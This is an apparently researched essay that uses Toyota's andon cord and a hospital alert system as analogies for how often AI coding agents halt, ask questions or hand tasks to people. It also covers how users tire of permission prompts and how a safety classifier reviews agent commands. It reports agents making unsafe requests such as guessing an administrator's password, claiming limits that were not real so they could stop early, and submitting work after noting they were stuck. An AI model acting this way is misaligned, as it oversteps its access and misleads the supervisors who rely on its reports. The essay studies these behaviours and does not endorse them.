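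The leader's reaction to a false pull affects how often workers pull later. Lean Blog's article on Toyota's 1992 booklet argues that the hardest test comes when a worker has been wrong twice in a row. If the leader looks annoyed, the worker will need stronger evidence before pulling again. A leader who treats the false alarm as a good catch will get more false pulls but fewer missed defects. That seems like a good trade, because a false pull takes an extra 30 seconds of the leader's time, while a missed defect means a defective car.

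### Removing the cause

Toyota keeps working on a problem after the line restarts. Doug Friesen, Georgetown's assembly manager in 1992, explained in Mishina's case that team leaders were responsible for responding quickly and group leaders for keeping the problem from coming back. Staff kept asking why a problem had occurred until they found its root cause. Many of the remedies are simple. Roser regularly sees Toyota workers mend or adapt their tools with duct tape and string, where a Western company might call in engineers.

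The benefits are largest at a new plant. Roser writes that a new Toyota line probably stops more than it runs in its first weeks. Staff remove the causes one by one, and within a few months the line runs at or near Toyota's usual efficiency. A supervisor who answered the first month's calls without removing their causes would get just as many in the second month.

Fixing the causes of pulls reduces overload, but it can also lower precision. Suppose a worker makes 12 pulls a shift, nine warranted and three false. If the plant fixes the causes of six of the warranted pulls, the worker makes only six pulls, but half of them are now false, compared with a quarter before. The worker's judgment hasn't changed, but the base rate of real problems has fallen. The leader has half as many calls to answer, but might start to think this worker worries too much. The remedy is to look for the causes of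 false pulls as well. Perhaps a worker often pulls the cord for harmless scratches because nobody has shown the team which scratches matter.

Improvements also take paid work time. On a tour of Toyota's truck plant in San Antonio, a visitor asked when the workers, who all looked fully occupied, made their improvements. The guide said they made them while the line was down or during overtime, according to Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message*.

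### A defect people got used to

In 1992, staff at Georgetown itself kept signaling a problem that nobody solved. Seats sometimes arrived damaged or did not fit the car. Managers had made an exception that let these cars stay on the line. Staff used the cord to signal that the line could continue and tagged the car, and someone fixed the seat at the end of the line.

The managers had sensible reasons. Everyone in final assembly already knew about the problem, workers could finish the car without a good seat, and waiting for a new seat would have stopped the line for too long. Toyota makes similar exceptions elsewhere. A guide in Toyota City told Lean Blog that staff can fix some defects at the end of the line, such as a steering wheel defect, but not a fault in wiring deep inside the car.

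But by the end of April 1992, the plant was building only about 85 percent of the cars it could have built, down from about 95 percent, a loss of 45 cars a shift. On May 1, managers found 18 cars with seat problems in the overflow parking area. Some had been there since April 27, although cars were supposed to leave within a shift or two. When Friesen went to the line to ask about seats, workers seemed puzzled that he kept asking, because they were used to the defects.

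One defect was a plastic hook that broke while workers were fitting a side cushion. A group leader had asked for a design change months earlier. The hook had broken seven times a shift when the new model came out, but by April it broke only once a shift. Changing the mold would cost the supplier about $50,000. It may well have been reasonable not to pay for that, but nobody had told the group leader what had happened to her request. Friesen blamed himself for letting the seat problem drag on.

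This resembles alarm fatigue, except that nobody doubted the signal. Workers and managers both knew the seats were bad, but pulling the cord no longer led to a repair on the spot or a search for the cause.

Toyota had a safeguard against this kind of drift, but cars with bad seats bypassed it. Cars with defects first went to a small repair area at the end of the line. When eight cars filled it, the line stopped and the managers had to meet, so it worked like an andon cord for managers. Mike DaPrile, who ran the assembly plant, had complained that the area was too small, but he learned that the parent company wanted him to stop at four cars. Cars that needed a new seat, however, moved on to the overflow parking area, which apparently had no such limit.

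### The cord at Ford and General Motors

The best-known plants that copied the andon cord had very few pulls. We might expect them to have had too many if workers naturally stopped the line too often when stopping was easy.

Ford had a stop cord long before Toyota's andon became famous. A 1931 book on Ford's River Rouge complex in Dearborn, Michigan, quoted in Lean Blog's history of the cord, describes workers who could stop the conveyor with a switch or an overhead cord. Managers expected them to do so. Each stop lit a numbered lamp in a control room, and the operator there sent a mechanic if the stop lasted more than two minutes.

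More than 70 years later, workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn hardly used their andon cords. The BBC blamed mistrust, but Liker gave a fuller explanation in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2*. Ford had worked with former Toyota employees for a couple of years before the plant opened. It had also created the job of team leader, someone who stayed off the line to answer calls. Then Ford's finance department announced that it would compare the plant with one in Kentucky that built similar trucks without team leaders, and would eliminate the job if the comparison didn't show its value.

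That comparison would have made the leaders look wasteful at first, because their wages show up immediately, while the savings from fewer defects come later and are harder to trace. Liker thinks the old culture prevailed, but that the arrangement would have worked with more time and better conditions, though he admits he can't prove it.

Managers at General Motors' plant in Oshawa, near Toronto, tried to reduce the number of pulls. A supervisor told Tierney that the plant used to get 17 a day and was aiming for six. Tierney points out that this target could encourage workers to look less carefully for problems. The plant could reach it by removing the causes of pulls or by workers keeping quiet, and the number of pulls would fall either way. Gary Convis, Georgetown's manager, told her that a line running 100 percent of the time was a bad sign, since life is never that perfect.

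A plant with few pulls can still have good quality. Oshawa won J.D. Power's quality award for North American plants for 2003, when it already had its cords. The Georgetown Camry, built by workers who pulled a dozen times a shift, slipped from third to eighth place in the firm's survey of new cars between 1990 and 1991. A plant can also find defects by inspection or prevent them through better design, so the number of pulls alone is a poor measure of quality.

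Roser has seen many andon systems fail. In one plant, workers' representatives objected to $30,000 worth of large monitors, and nobody turned them on. Elsewhere, managers told workers to stop the line but then reacted badly when they did. He thinks understaffing is a common cause of failure. If nobody has time to respond, workers soon learn that pulling is pointless and pass the problem on to the next station.

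A logistics employee at a West Virginia plant of Hino, a truck maker that belonged to the Toyota group, made a similar complaint in a 2019 review quoted on Lean Blog. The employee wrote that team leaders were usually covering a station themselves and so weren't really available to lead. Lean Blog also covers about sixty reviews by workers at three Ford plants, several of which described pressure to keep the line running. Such reviews are anonymous and come from whoever chooses to write one, so they show that the complaint exists but not how common it is.

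### Virginia Mason's alerts

The most thorough copy of andon may be in a hospital. In 2002, executives from Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle visited Toyota in Japan and came home wanting a similar system for medical errors. The hospital's quality chief, Cathie Furman, recalls in Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade* that people feared mistakes were so common in medicine that "we would never get the line started again."

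The hospital called its halts Patient Safety Alerts. At first, staff were supposed to raise one only for actual harm or a near miss. An executive had to drop everything and respond. If the executive thought an event didn't qualify, the dispute went to Furman, and if she was unsure, to the chief executive. Dismissing an alert therefore took more effort than accepting it, whereas a busy person can dismiss a permission prompt or silence a bedside monitor with one press.

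The flood of alerts never came, and Furman found many staff members reluctant to raise any at all. Some said they had reported problems before and nothing had happened. Others thought colleagues would shun them or that reporting took too long. Nurses also feared angry doctors, and one doctor did berate a nurse who had refused to start chemotherapy without two required tests. The head of cancer services raised an alert about the doctor's behavior, and the hospital took the doctor off duty while it investigated. Senior executives thanked the nurse personally, and staff across the hospital soon heard the story.

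The requirement that events be significant delayed fixes, because staff and executives often disagreed about what was significant and spent a long time deciding. In February 2005 the hospital dropped the requirement and asked for an alert about anything that could affect a patient's safety or well-being. It sorted alerts by severity into three colors. About 1 percent were red, meaning life-threatening or otherwise very serious, 8 percent were orange, and 91 percent were yellow. Furman's examples of yellow alerts include an out-of-date tuna sandwich and slow elevators.

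In signal detection terms, the hospital deliberately lowered the threshold for an alert. If only red and orange alerts had counted as warranted, precision would have been about 9 percent, close to the level at which a rational supervisor in the earlier example would start to ignore every alert. But the colors let executives tell urgent alerts from minor ones, and the hospital valued yellow alerts because they revealed small faults before anyone got hurt. One observer explains in Relias Media's *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* that employees are required to report, not just allowed to.

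According to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*, staff raised the 50,000th alert in September 2014 and were averaging a record 879 a month by the end of that year. The total works out at roughly 340 a month over the program's first 12 years, so the early rate must have been much lower. If the proportions by color had stayed the same, about nine of the 879 alerts would have been red and about 70 orange.

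The hospital's leaders wanted still more alerts and set a goal of 1,000 a month. This is the opposite of Oshawa's target but has a similar weakness, because staff can meet it either by reporting problems they used to hide or by reporting trivial ones. In the second case, the goal would cause halt inflation.

The published results are encouraging, but they don't show that the alerts caused the improvement. Liability claims against the hospital fell by 74 percent between May 2005 and May 2015. In 2013, 80 percent of respondents to the safety survey agreed that staff speak up freely when they see something that may harm a patient. However, the figures come from an institute that shares the hospital's name, there is no comparison hospital, and Virginia Mason changed many other things in those years. The figures also don't show how quickly executives responded as alerts increased. In 2015 the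 hospital gave staff a way to track their alerts because they had asked for one, so some of them probably hadn't known what became of their reports.

Virginia Mason also never tested its system at anything near Toyota's frequency. Its roughly 5,000 employees raised 879 alerts a month, or about two per employee per year. In 1992, a Georgetown worker typically pulled the cord more than twice in a morning.

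### Silence and neglect

In most of these failed or struggling copies of andon, people halted too rarely. At least for people, this counts against the first step in the worry, that making halting easier leads to more halts. A cord makes halting physically easy, but it doesn't remove the social reasons for keeping quiet or ensure that anyone will help, so pulls may barely increase.

The evidence is weaker than the number of stories suggests. The fuller explanation of what happened at Dearborn comes from one expert's recollections. Roser calls part of his own article a rant. Many who write about andon are consultants or trainers who believe managers suppress bad news, and they may notice silence more readily than a worker who pulls the cord too often. None of them compares similar plants with and without andon, or tracks how leaders' response times change as pulls increase.

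Toyota also differs from the companies that copied it in many ways besides the cord. At Georgetown, Toyota put tens of thousands of applicants through rigorous tests and interviews, and Tierney reports that critics thought the process weeded out nonconformists. Workers chosen this way may pull the cord more responsibly than others. Toyota's leaders might also respond to pulls more reliably than leaders elsewhere, even under the same rules.

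Workers may rarely pull the cord because earlier calls went unanswered. Suppose workers at a new plant pull it often, but an overstretched leader answers only half the calls. The workers conclude that pulling is useless and mostly stop. A year later, a visitor sees two pulls a week and blames a culture of fear, when the original cause was too many calls for one leader. Roser's account of understaffed plants fits this sequence. So does Liker and Meier's warning, reported by Lean Blog, that installing cords in a plant with an unstable process and nobody free to respond will overload its help system.

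So the third link, from frequent halts to neglect, could be real in factories without leaving many ignored pulls to count. Neglect tends to reduce the number of halts there because a worker who gets no answer gives up, whereas a bedside monitor keeps sounding whether or not anyone comes. The neglect in those factory cases would come from overload, since the problems were genuine and the leader had no time. No account here describes workers pulling over trifles until a leader who has time to come stops believing them.

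## Whether AI agents halt too often when halting is easy

Workers at Ford's Dearborn plant could stop the line by pulling a cord but hardly ever did. An AI agent doesn't risk annoying a foreman by stopping, so it might react differently when stopping becomes easy. Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, giving the same agents the same broken tasks with and without a tool for handing the problem to a person. With the tool, most agents stopped much sooner when they were really stuck, but they also handed over a few tasks they could have finished.

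### How ImpasseBench works

For their test, ImpasseBench, Chen and colleagues took 102 tasks from ten Python projects. Each task had a bug that an agent could repair. They then broke the agent's working environment in one of twelve ways. Six faults, such as a full disk or locked source code, needed outside help to clear. Three kept the agent from testing a repair but still let it write one. Two went away when the agent tried again. In the twelfth condition, the reported bug was no longer there.

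Eight models attempted the tasks twice, once with basic tools and once with those plus an escalation tool, which ended the run and filed a ticket asking for help. Together with runs on undamaged tasks, this gave 9,684 matched pairs.

To tell a timely stop from a premature one, the researchers marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know that it was stuck. For locked source code, the agent had to have an edit refused and either see proof that another user owned the file or be refused when it tried to change the file's permissions. For a lost connection to the sandbox, the isolated computer where the agent works, three calls in a row had to fail, because the temporary version of this fault always cleared after two failed calls. A program applied these rules, which the agents never saw, to the logs.

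The tool came with instructions to use it for lasting problems that agents couldn't solve themselves, and Chen and colleagues did not test the two separately. Agents could already stop by submitting unverified work, so the tool saved them hardly any effort. The instructions may have mattered more, because they made asking for help an acceptable way to finish. If so, the experiment is better evidence about the effect of telling agents to ask for help than about the effect of making it easier.

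### When the agent is really stuck

| Outcome under lasting faults | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Used up the 80-step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Stopped within ten steps of sufficient evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Average tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Made an unsafe request after sufficient evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |
| Stopped before sufficient evidence | 1.34% | 0.85% |

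Stops on thin evidence became slightly rarer when halting was easier, falling from about 58 runs to 37. If easier halting had simply lowered the agents' threshold, these stops should have become more common. But the figures cover only lasting faults, where even a hasty stop responds to a real problem, so they don't measure false halts.

The number of runs with an unsafe request, such as guessing an administrator's password, fell from 166 to 29. Part of that drop may be due to shorter runs, which leave less time for misbehavior. One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, accounted for 24 of the remaining 29.

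The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Filed a ticket | Hit the run limit without the tool | Hit the run limit with the tool | Tickets with enough information to act on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 0% | 0% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.7% | 40.5% | 0.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.8% | 0% | 0% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0% | 48.8% | 12.2% | 76.0% |
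| Kimi K2.5 | 82.0% | 87.1% | 13.8% | 52.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.9% | 90.4% | 25.8% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 49.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.7% | 0.6% | 0% | 86.9% |

Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 seldom stopped by themselves until they had the tool. The two GPT-5.6 models always stopped even without it, and the tool only made them stop sooner. Terra, for example, made about ten calls after it had sufficient evidence without the tool, and fewer than two with it.

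Qwen3-Coder 30B filed few tickets and usually stopped by submitting unverified work instead. It ended 96.5 percent of its runs this way without the ticket tool, and mostly continued to do so with it. A developer who receives such a submission has to notice the word "unverified" and find out what went wrong, whereas in a ticket the model asks for specific help.

### Needless handoffs

The clearest false halts came from the temporary sandbox fault. In ten of the 816 runs with this fault and the escalation tool, the agent handed the task to a person although the sandbox would have worked on the next try. GPT-5.6 Terra made nine of these handoffs and Kimi K2.5 made one. In all ten runs, the agent handed off the task without having written any repair.

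In each of the ten handoffs, the agent first encountered the fault while using its file editor. Terra gave up in nine of the 15 runs that began this way, but in none of the 87 where a shell command failed first. In 14 other runs, Terra and Kimi continued after the same editor error. All 14 runs produced a repair, and eight of those repairs passed the hidden tests. At that rate, about six of the ten handoffs would probably have ended in working repairs if the agents had continued.

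With the tool, Terra's success rate under temporary faults fell from 70.1 to 63.7 percent, or 13 fewer repairs in 204 runs. The needless handoffs can't explain all of the decline, because all ten occurred under the sandbox fault, while five of the 13 fewer repairs were under the other temporary fault, in which a version-control command fails once. GPT-5.6 Sol also completed five fewer repairs under the sandbox fault, even though it made no needless handoffs. Chen and colleagues do not report Terra's decline as statistically significant, and some of it is probably due to chance.

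Agents in the benchmark made ten false halts and filed 3,150 tickets under lasting faults. False halts would likely make up a larger share in ordinary work, because nearly half of all benchmark runs had a lasting fault, a far higher rate than agents are likely to meet there. Suppose 1,000 tasks run into trouble, with a lasting fault in 20 and a brief outage in the other 980. At the average rates for the eight models, agents would make about 15 warranted halts and 12 false ones, a precision of 55 percent. At Terra's rates, they would make 19 warranted halts and 86 false ones, a precision of 18 percent. Most real tasks have no outage at all, so the true figures should be better, but the example shows that a model can do extremely well on ImpasseBench and still interrupt its supervisor mostly with false halts.

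The scoring may also have hidden some needless handoffs. When a fault only prevented testing, the agent could still write a repair and submit it as unverified. But the researchers also counted a ticket as correct in these cases, even if the agent hadn't written a repair first.

### More halts and better ones

Chen and colleagues also tried to make Qwen3-Coder 30B halt more often by adding a monitor, a simple program that scans the agent's log for combinations of errors that indicate a problem such as a locked file. When the monitor finds one, it reminds the agent to consider what work is still possible and offers a ticket with the recorded errors filled in, but the agent decides what to do next.

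In a test on 102 new tasks, each run under five lasting faults, the monitor raised the number of handoffs from 83 to 217 in 510 runs. This time a script removed the obstacle after each handoff and let the agent continue, and the share of tasks the agent solved rose from 7.6 to 21.8 percent. On 149 undamaged tasks, the agent made no handoffs with or without the reminders.

The researchers also applied a stricter standard that required the agent to have a well-supported diagnosis, be ready for outside help, and write a truthful ticket. None of the 83 original handoffs met it, compared with 108 of the 217 made with the monitor. Halts became much more common and their quality rose, which is the opposite of halt inflation. Besides encouraging the agent to stop, the monitor gathered scattered evidence into one place, which in signal detection terms should raise d′ as well as lower the threshold.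 The ready-made ticket presumably helped too.

In the main experiment, 74.1 percent of the tickets gave the recipient enough information to act. Nearly all the rest were vague about the agent's progress. Kimi K2.5 filed four times as many tickets as Qwen3-Coder 30B, but a much smaller share of Kimi's gave enough information, so frequent halting did not guarantee clear tickets.

GPT-5.6 Terra produced these ratings, and its own tickets scored highest. It was not told which model had written each ticket, but its ratings may still be biased toward its own writing style. Chen and colleagues have not checked the ratings against human judgment.

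### Questions nobody needed

A locked file is an unusually clear reason to stop. In everyday work, an agent more often halts to ask what the user wants, and it is worse at judging when to do that.

In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 419 unclear programming tasks and 80 complete ones. The agents could ask up to five questions per task, and another model compared these with a list of needed questions. An agent built on GPT-5.5 asked sparingly, and 59 percent of its questions were useful, but it asked only 15 percent of those on the list. Averaged over four models, 42 percent of questions were useful and agents asked 19 percent of the needed ones. The agents therefore asked many unnecessary questions and missed most of the necessary ones. The true share of useful questions may be somewhat higher, because a sensible question missing from the list counted as useless.

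A question that an agent could have answered itself takes up its supervisor's time. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) note in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that when several agents share one supervisor, such a question may also delay one that only the supervisor can answer.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave agents 300 tasks, each with three to five hidden gaps. An agent would notice most of these gaps only after starting work. It could ask a simulated colleague, who answered questions about the gaps and called any others irrelevant. In the table, recall is the share of gaps that the agent asked about.

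| Model | Database tasks: precision | Database tasks: recall | Software tasks: precision | Software tasks: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 55% | 14% | 57% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54% | 23% | 52% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 59% | 48% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 61% | 26% | 35% |

The models solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks when given all the information up front, but the best model solved only 39 percent when it had to ask for that information. Claude Opus 4.6 asked good questions about databases, but three quarters of its questions about software were irrelevant, so a model can be good at asking in one domain and bad in another. In 45 percent of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work without asking for help.

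Making agents ask more can lower precision, as the second link in the worry predicts. Fang and colleagues also tested an older method, ClarifyGPT, in which a model writes several programs for the same task and asks the user about differences in their behavior. On average, agents using it asked 28 percent of the needed questions, up from 19, but only 17 percent of their questions were useful, down from 42. Many of the differences were probably programming mistakes.

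Fang and colleagues' method avoids this trade-off by testing each question before anyone sees it. The agent drafts many candidate questions and imagines two plausible answers to each. It then writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. If the answer makes no consistent difference to the results, the agent drops the question. It also drops questions already answered in the task description, and after each reply it reconsiders which questions are still worth asking.

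With this method, agents asked 38 percent of the needed questions, and 45 percent of the questions they asked were useful. Both figures were higher than when agents decided for themselves. Redundant questions were a large part of the problem. With GPT-5-mini, 36 percent of questions were useful under the full method, but 21 percent were when the agent did not reconsider its remaining questions after each reply.

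Agents also tend to ask late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, watched three models in 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but every task lacked something, so asking in half of them isn't obviously too much. (An agent could complete some of the tasks correctly anyway.)

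The timing of the agents' questions is harder to defend. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through the session, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. In a separate experiment on shorter tasks, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information themselves at set points. Agents told their real goal a tenth of the way through succeeded 78 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent when told halfway through and 40 percent when never told. Even a good question can therefore interrupt the supervisor for little benefit, because the agent has already done the work the wrong way.

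### Asking in real use

Benchmarks can't show how often agents halt when they work for real people. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asks questions more often as tasks get harder, which suggests that it has some sense of when it needs help. Anthropic's article uses the phrase "more than twice as often" for two different comparisons. In the main text, Anthropic compares Claude Code's questions on the most complex tasks with those on the simplest. In the summary, which the investment society CFA UK reposted, it compares Claude Code's questions on the most complex tasks with the user's interruptions.

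According to the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4 percent of turns on the most complex tasks and was interrupted in 7.1 percent. The ratio is 2.3, so the summary's version holds. The other comparison is also true if Claude Code asks in fewer than 8.2 percent of turns on the simplest tasks. Neither comparison measures how many of the questions were necessary. Another 11 percent of Claude Code's stops were to get approval before acting. Claude itself sorted the stops by reason, and nobody asked users whether they minded the stops.

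A live test of a customer service assistant gives a better hint that some halts are needless. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) compares an old and a new version of the assistant. The old version offered to connect the customer to a person in 9.56 percent of its replies, and the new one in 2.49 percent. Yet the rate at which customers reached a person fell only from 8.56 to 8.20 percent.

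The number of offers fell by about three quarters, but not many fewer people got human help, so most of the missing offers were probably unnecessary. Making an offer takes an assistant no effort, and it is a safe reply when the assistant has nothing better. The comparison is imperfect because the new version differed in other ways and some customers may have found another route to a person. It is still the best evidence here that a deployed system halted too often when halting was easy.

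### Wanting to finish early

The agents in ImpasseBench often kept working on tasks they could not finish. On open-ended tasks, agents may instead look for permission to stop. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) had coding agents speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. More work might always make a kernel a little faster, so the agent has to judge when continuing is pointless.

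In the sessions that used Claude Code, the agent asked the researchers 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to stop or accept the current result. The agent also claimed 126 times that it had reached a limit or that something was impossible. Several of these limits were not real. In one case the agent reported a "genuine ceiling", but when the researchers questioned it, the agent found a delay outside the kernel. Removing the delay raised the average speed from 1.02 to 1.13 times that of the standard program.

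Oliaro and colleagues handled many of these stops automatically. Whenever the agent tried to finish, a program checked whether it had met its targets and, if not, sent it back to work. The program did this 59 times without the supervisor having to read anything. But it would also have sent back an agent that had correctly judged it had reached a limit, so the 59 stops were not necessarily mistakes. The evidence comes from a few sessions on one kind of task, and the same people steered the agent and analyzed what it did.

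### Training and time

Chen and colleagues changed the agents' tools and instructions but did not retrain any model. Training could have a stronger effect on how often an agent halts, and the limited evidence looks encouraging. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, the model got a further reward for the share of gaps it had found. Both precision and recall improved on new tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and vice versa.

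The size of the penalty determines how speculative a question can be. Counting only the rewards for individual questions, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of hitting a real gap is above 25 percent. In a task with four gaps, each one found adds 0.25 at the end, which lowers the threshold to about 15 percent. Without the penalty, any question with some chance of success would be worth asking, so an agent would have an incentive to flood its supervisor with questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes a simpler scheme, in which a model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and loses a fixed amount for every question it asks. The fixed deduction works like the fee Takáts proposed for bank reports.

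Both schemes penalize bad questions. In the work discussed here, nobody has trained an agent with a reward for halting itself, and halt inflation seems most likely under such a reward. A developer might add one after an agent deleted something important without asking.

These experiments also end when the task does. The simulated colleagues always answer at once and never lose patience, so an agent can't learn that people have begun to ignore it. The closest thing to a longer record comes from Anthropic's own staff, whose interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But counting people's interventions doesn't show whether the agent's own halts changed in frequency or usefulness.

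## How people respond to frequent requests from AI agents

Real users of coding agents can lose patience, unlike the simulated colleagues in the benchmarks, and they have to respond to permission prompts as well as halts. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how carefully people read these prompts. About six in seven testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

### One dangerous command

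Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

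Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused a command. A classifier, a second AI model that can review actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so they would have added little as a second check.

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17 percent of the time early in a session, but only about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more prompts. The classifier did equally well throughout. Alarm fatigue would produce this kind of decline, but unlike Turan's simulated reviewer, these testers did badly from the start.

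Accumulated prompts explain only part of the failure, perhaps a small part. If all 1,053 testers had refused at the early rate, about 179 would have refused, only 36 more than actually did, and the other 874 would still have approved. This estimate may understate the role of fatigue, since "early" need not mean the first prompt, and some testers may already have had a habit of clicking yes from their own work.

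Some of the decline may have causes other than fatigue. Only people in long sessions could reach 50 prompts, and they may have had harder tasks or may have approved everything quickly from the start. Someone near the end of a long session may simply want to finish.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it's unclear why they caught fewer harmful ones over time. In real use, people reject about 3 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate throughout, their d′, which measures how well they told harmful commands from harmless ones, fell from about 0.9 early on to 0.2 after 50 prompts, which is close to guessing. But if they came to refuse fewer commands of every kind, they may have read as carefully as before and only raised their threshold for objecting.

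### Why most testers missed the danger early on

Commands can be hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* sorts 290 user reports by cause, and 31 of them involve approval prompts that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the display matters. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent then asks to send a file that it has built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the file name both look fine, so the request gives nothing away by itself. Each volunteer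 saw one of four displays, and the d′ values here follow from the two approval rates:

| Display | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s | 1.3 |
| Exact details of the action added | 43% | 90% | 23 s | 1.4 |
| User's restriction and a log of earlier steps added | 33% | 88% | 39 s | 1.6 |
| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s | 1.8 |

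Volunteers who saw only a short description of each action approved more than half of the unsafe ones. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this, since they made only 12 decisions. More information helped a lot but took about twice as long to read. The benefit of organizing the same facts around the action's consequence is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best display, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

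Low expectation of danger could also explain the early misses. Half the actions in this study were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts. A tester who had seen only harmless commands had good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. This may explain some of the gap between 55 percent approval in this study and 86 percent in Anthropic's, though the participants and the commands also differed.

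The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 82 percent said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. That is sensible, and the same people might check a command more carefully if it could wipe their own disk.

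Testers who know that someone is evaluating them are probably more careful than usual, and a developer at work has distractions that a tester lacks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an agent's user wants the task finished but must also judge whether each step is safe, which requires keeping track of the agent's plan and everything it has done so far. Refusing a request may protect the user's files, but it also delays their work.

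Anthropic published the experiment in an article announcing that the classifier would become the default for most subscribers, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, especially about malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads. A chart caption that he reproduces calls the participants developers, while Anthropic's text calls them professional testers. The difference matters because developers should be better at recognizing dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense only if a careful expert does much better than these testers did.

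### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many users click through by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't show this. Suppose 1,000 prompts include ten dangerous commands. A careful user refuses nine of the dangerous commands and 21 that are harmless but unwanted. A careless user refuses 30 commands at random and will probably approve all ten dangerous ones. Both users approve 97 percent of the prompts. To tell them apart, we have to know which commands were dangerous, as in the experiment.

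Anthropic had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. So people do approve harmful actions in real work. The comparison is weaker evidence that the classifier is safer, because users who chose manual approval may have had different tasks.

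In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 percent of developers said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77 percent reported looking more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent did so when a request was unexpected. They pay more attention to requests that seem important, much as nurses do with alarms, and this will fail when a dangerous command looks routine.

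Developers who carefully review their agents' code can still neglect approval requests. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67 percent among the rest, which are not clearly different. Developers were most careful with requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, but 21 percent still often approved those without close review.

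Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

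### Rules that replace the prompt

Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice is almost the same. The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about one percentage point a week, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

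A narrow rule for a harmless command removes interruptions without losing anything. Setting a broad rule is more like a nurse switching off blood-pressure monitoring to stop the noise, because dangerous commands then run unseen along with harmless ones. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, so software shouldn't treat a long run of them as future permission.

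Standing rules also make the approval rate harder to interpret. They remove commands that the user would have approved anyway, which should lower the approval rate for the remaining prompts. Yet the rate Anthropic reported rose from 93 percent in March to 97 percent in August. Users may have become less careful, agents may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the two figures may cover different groups of users.

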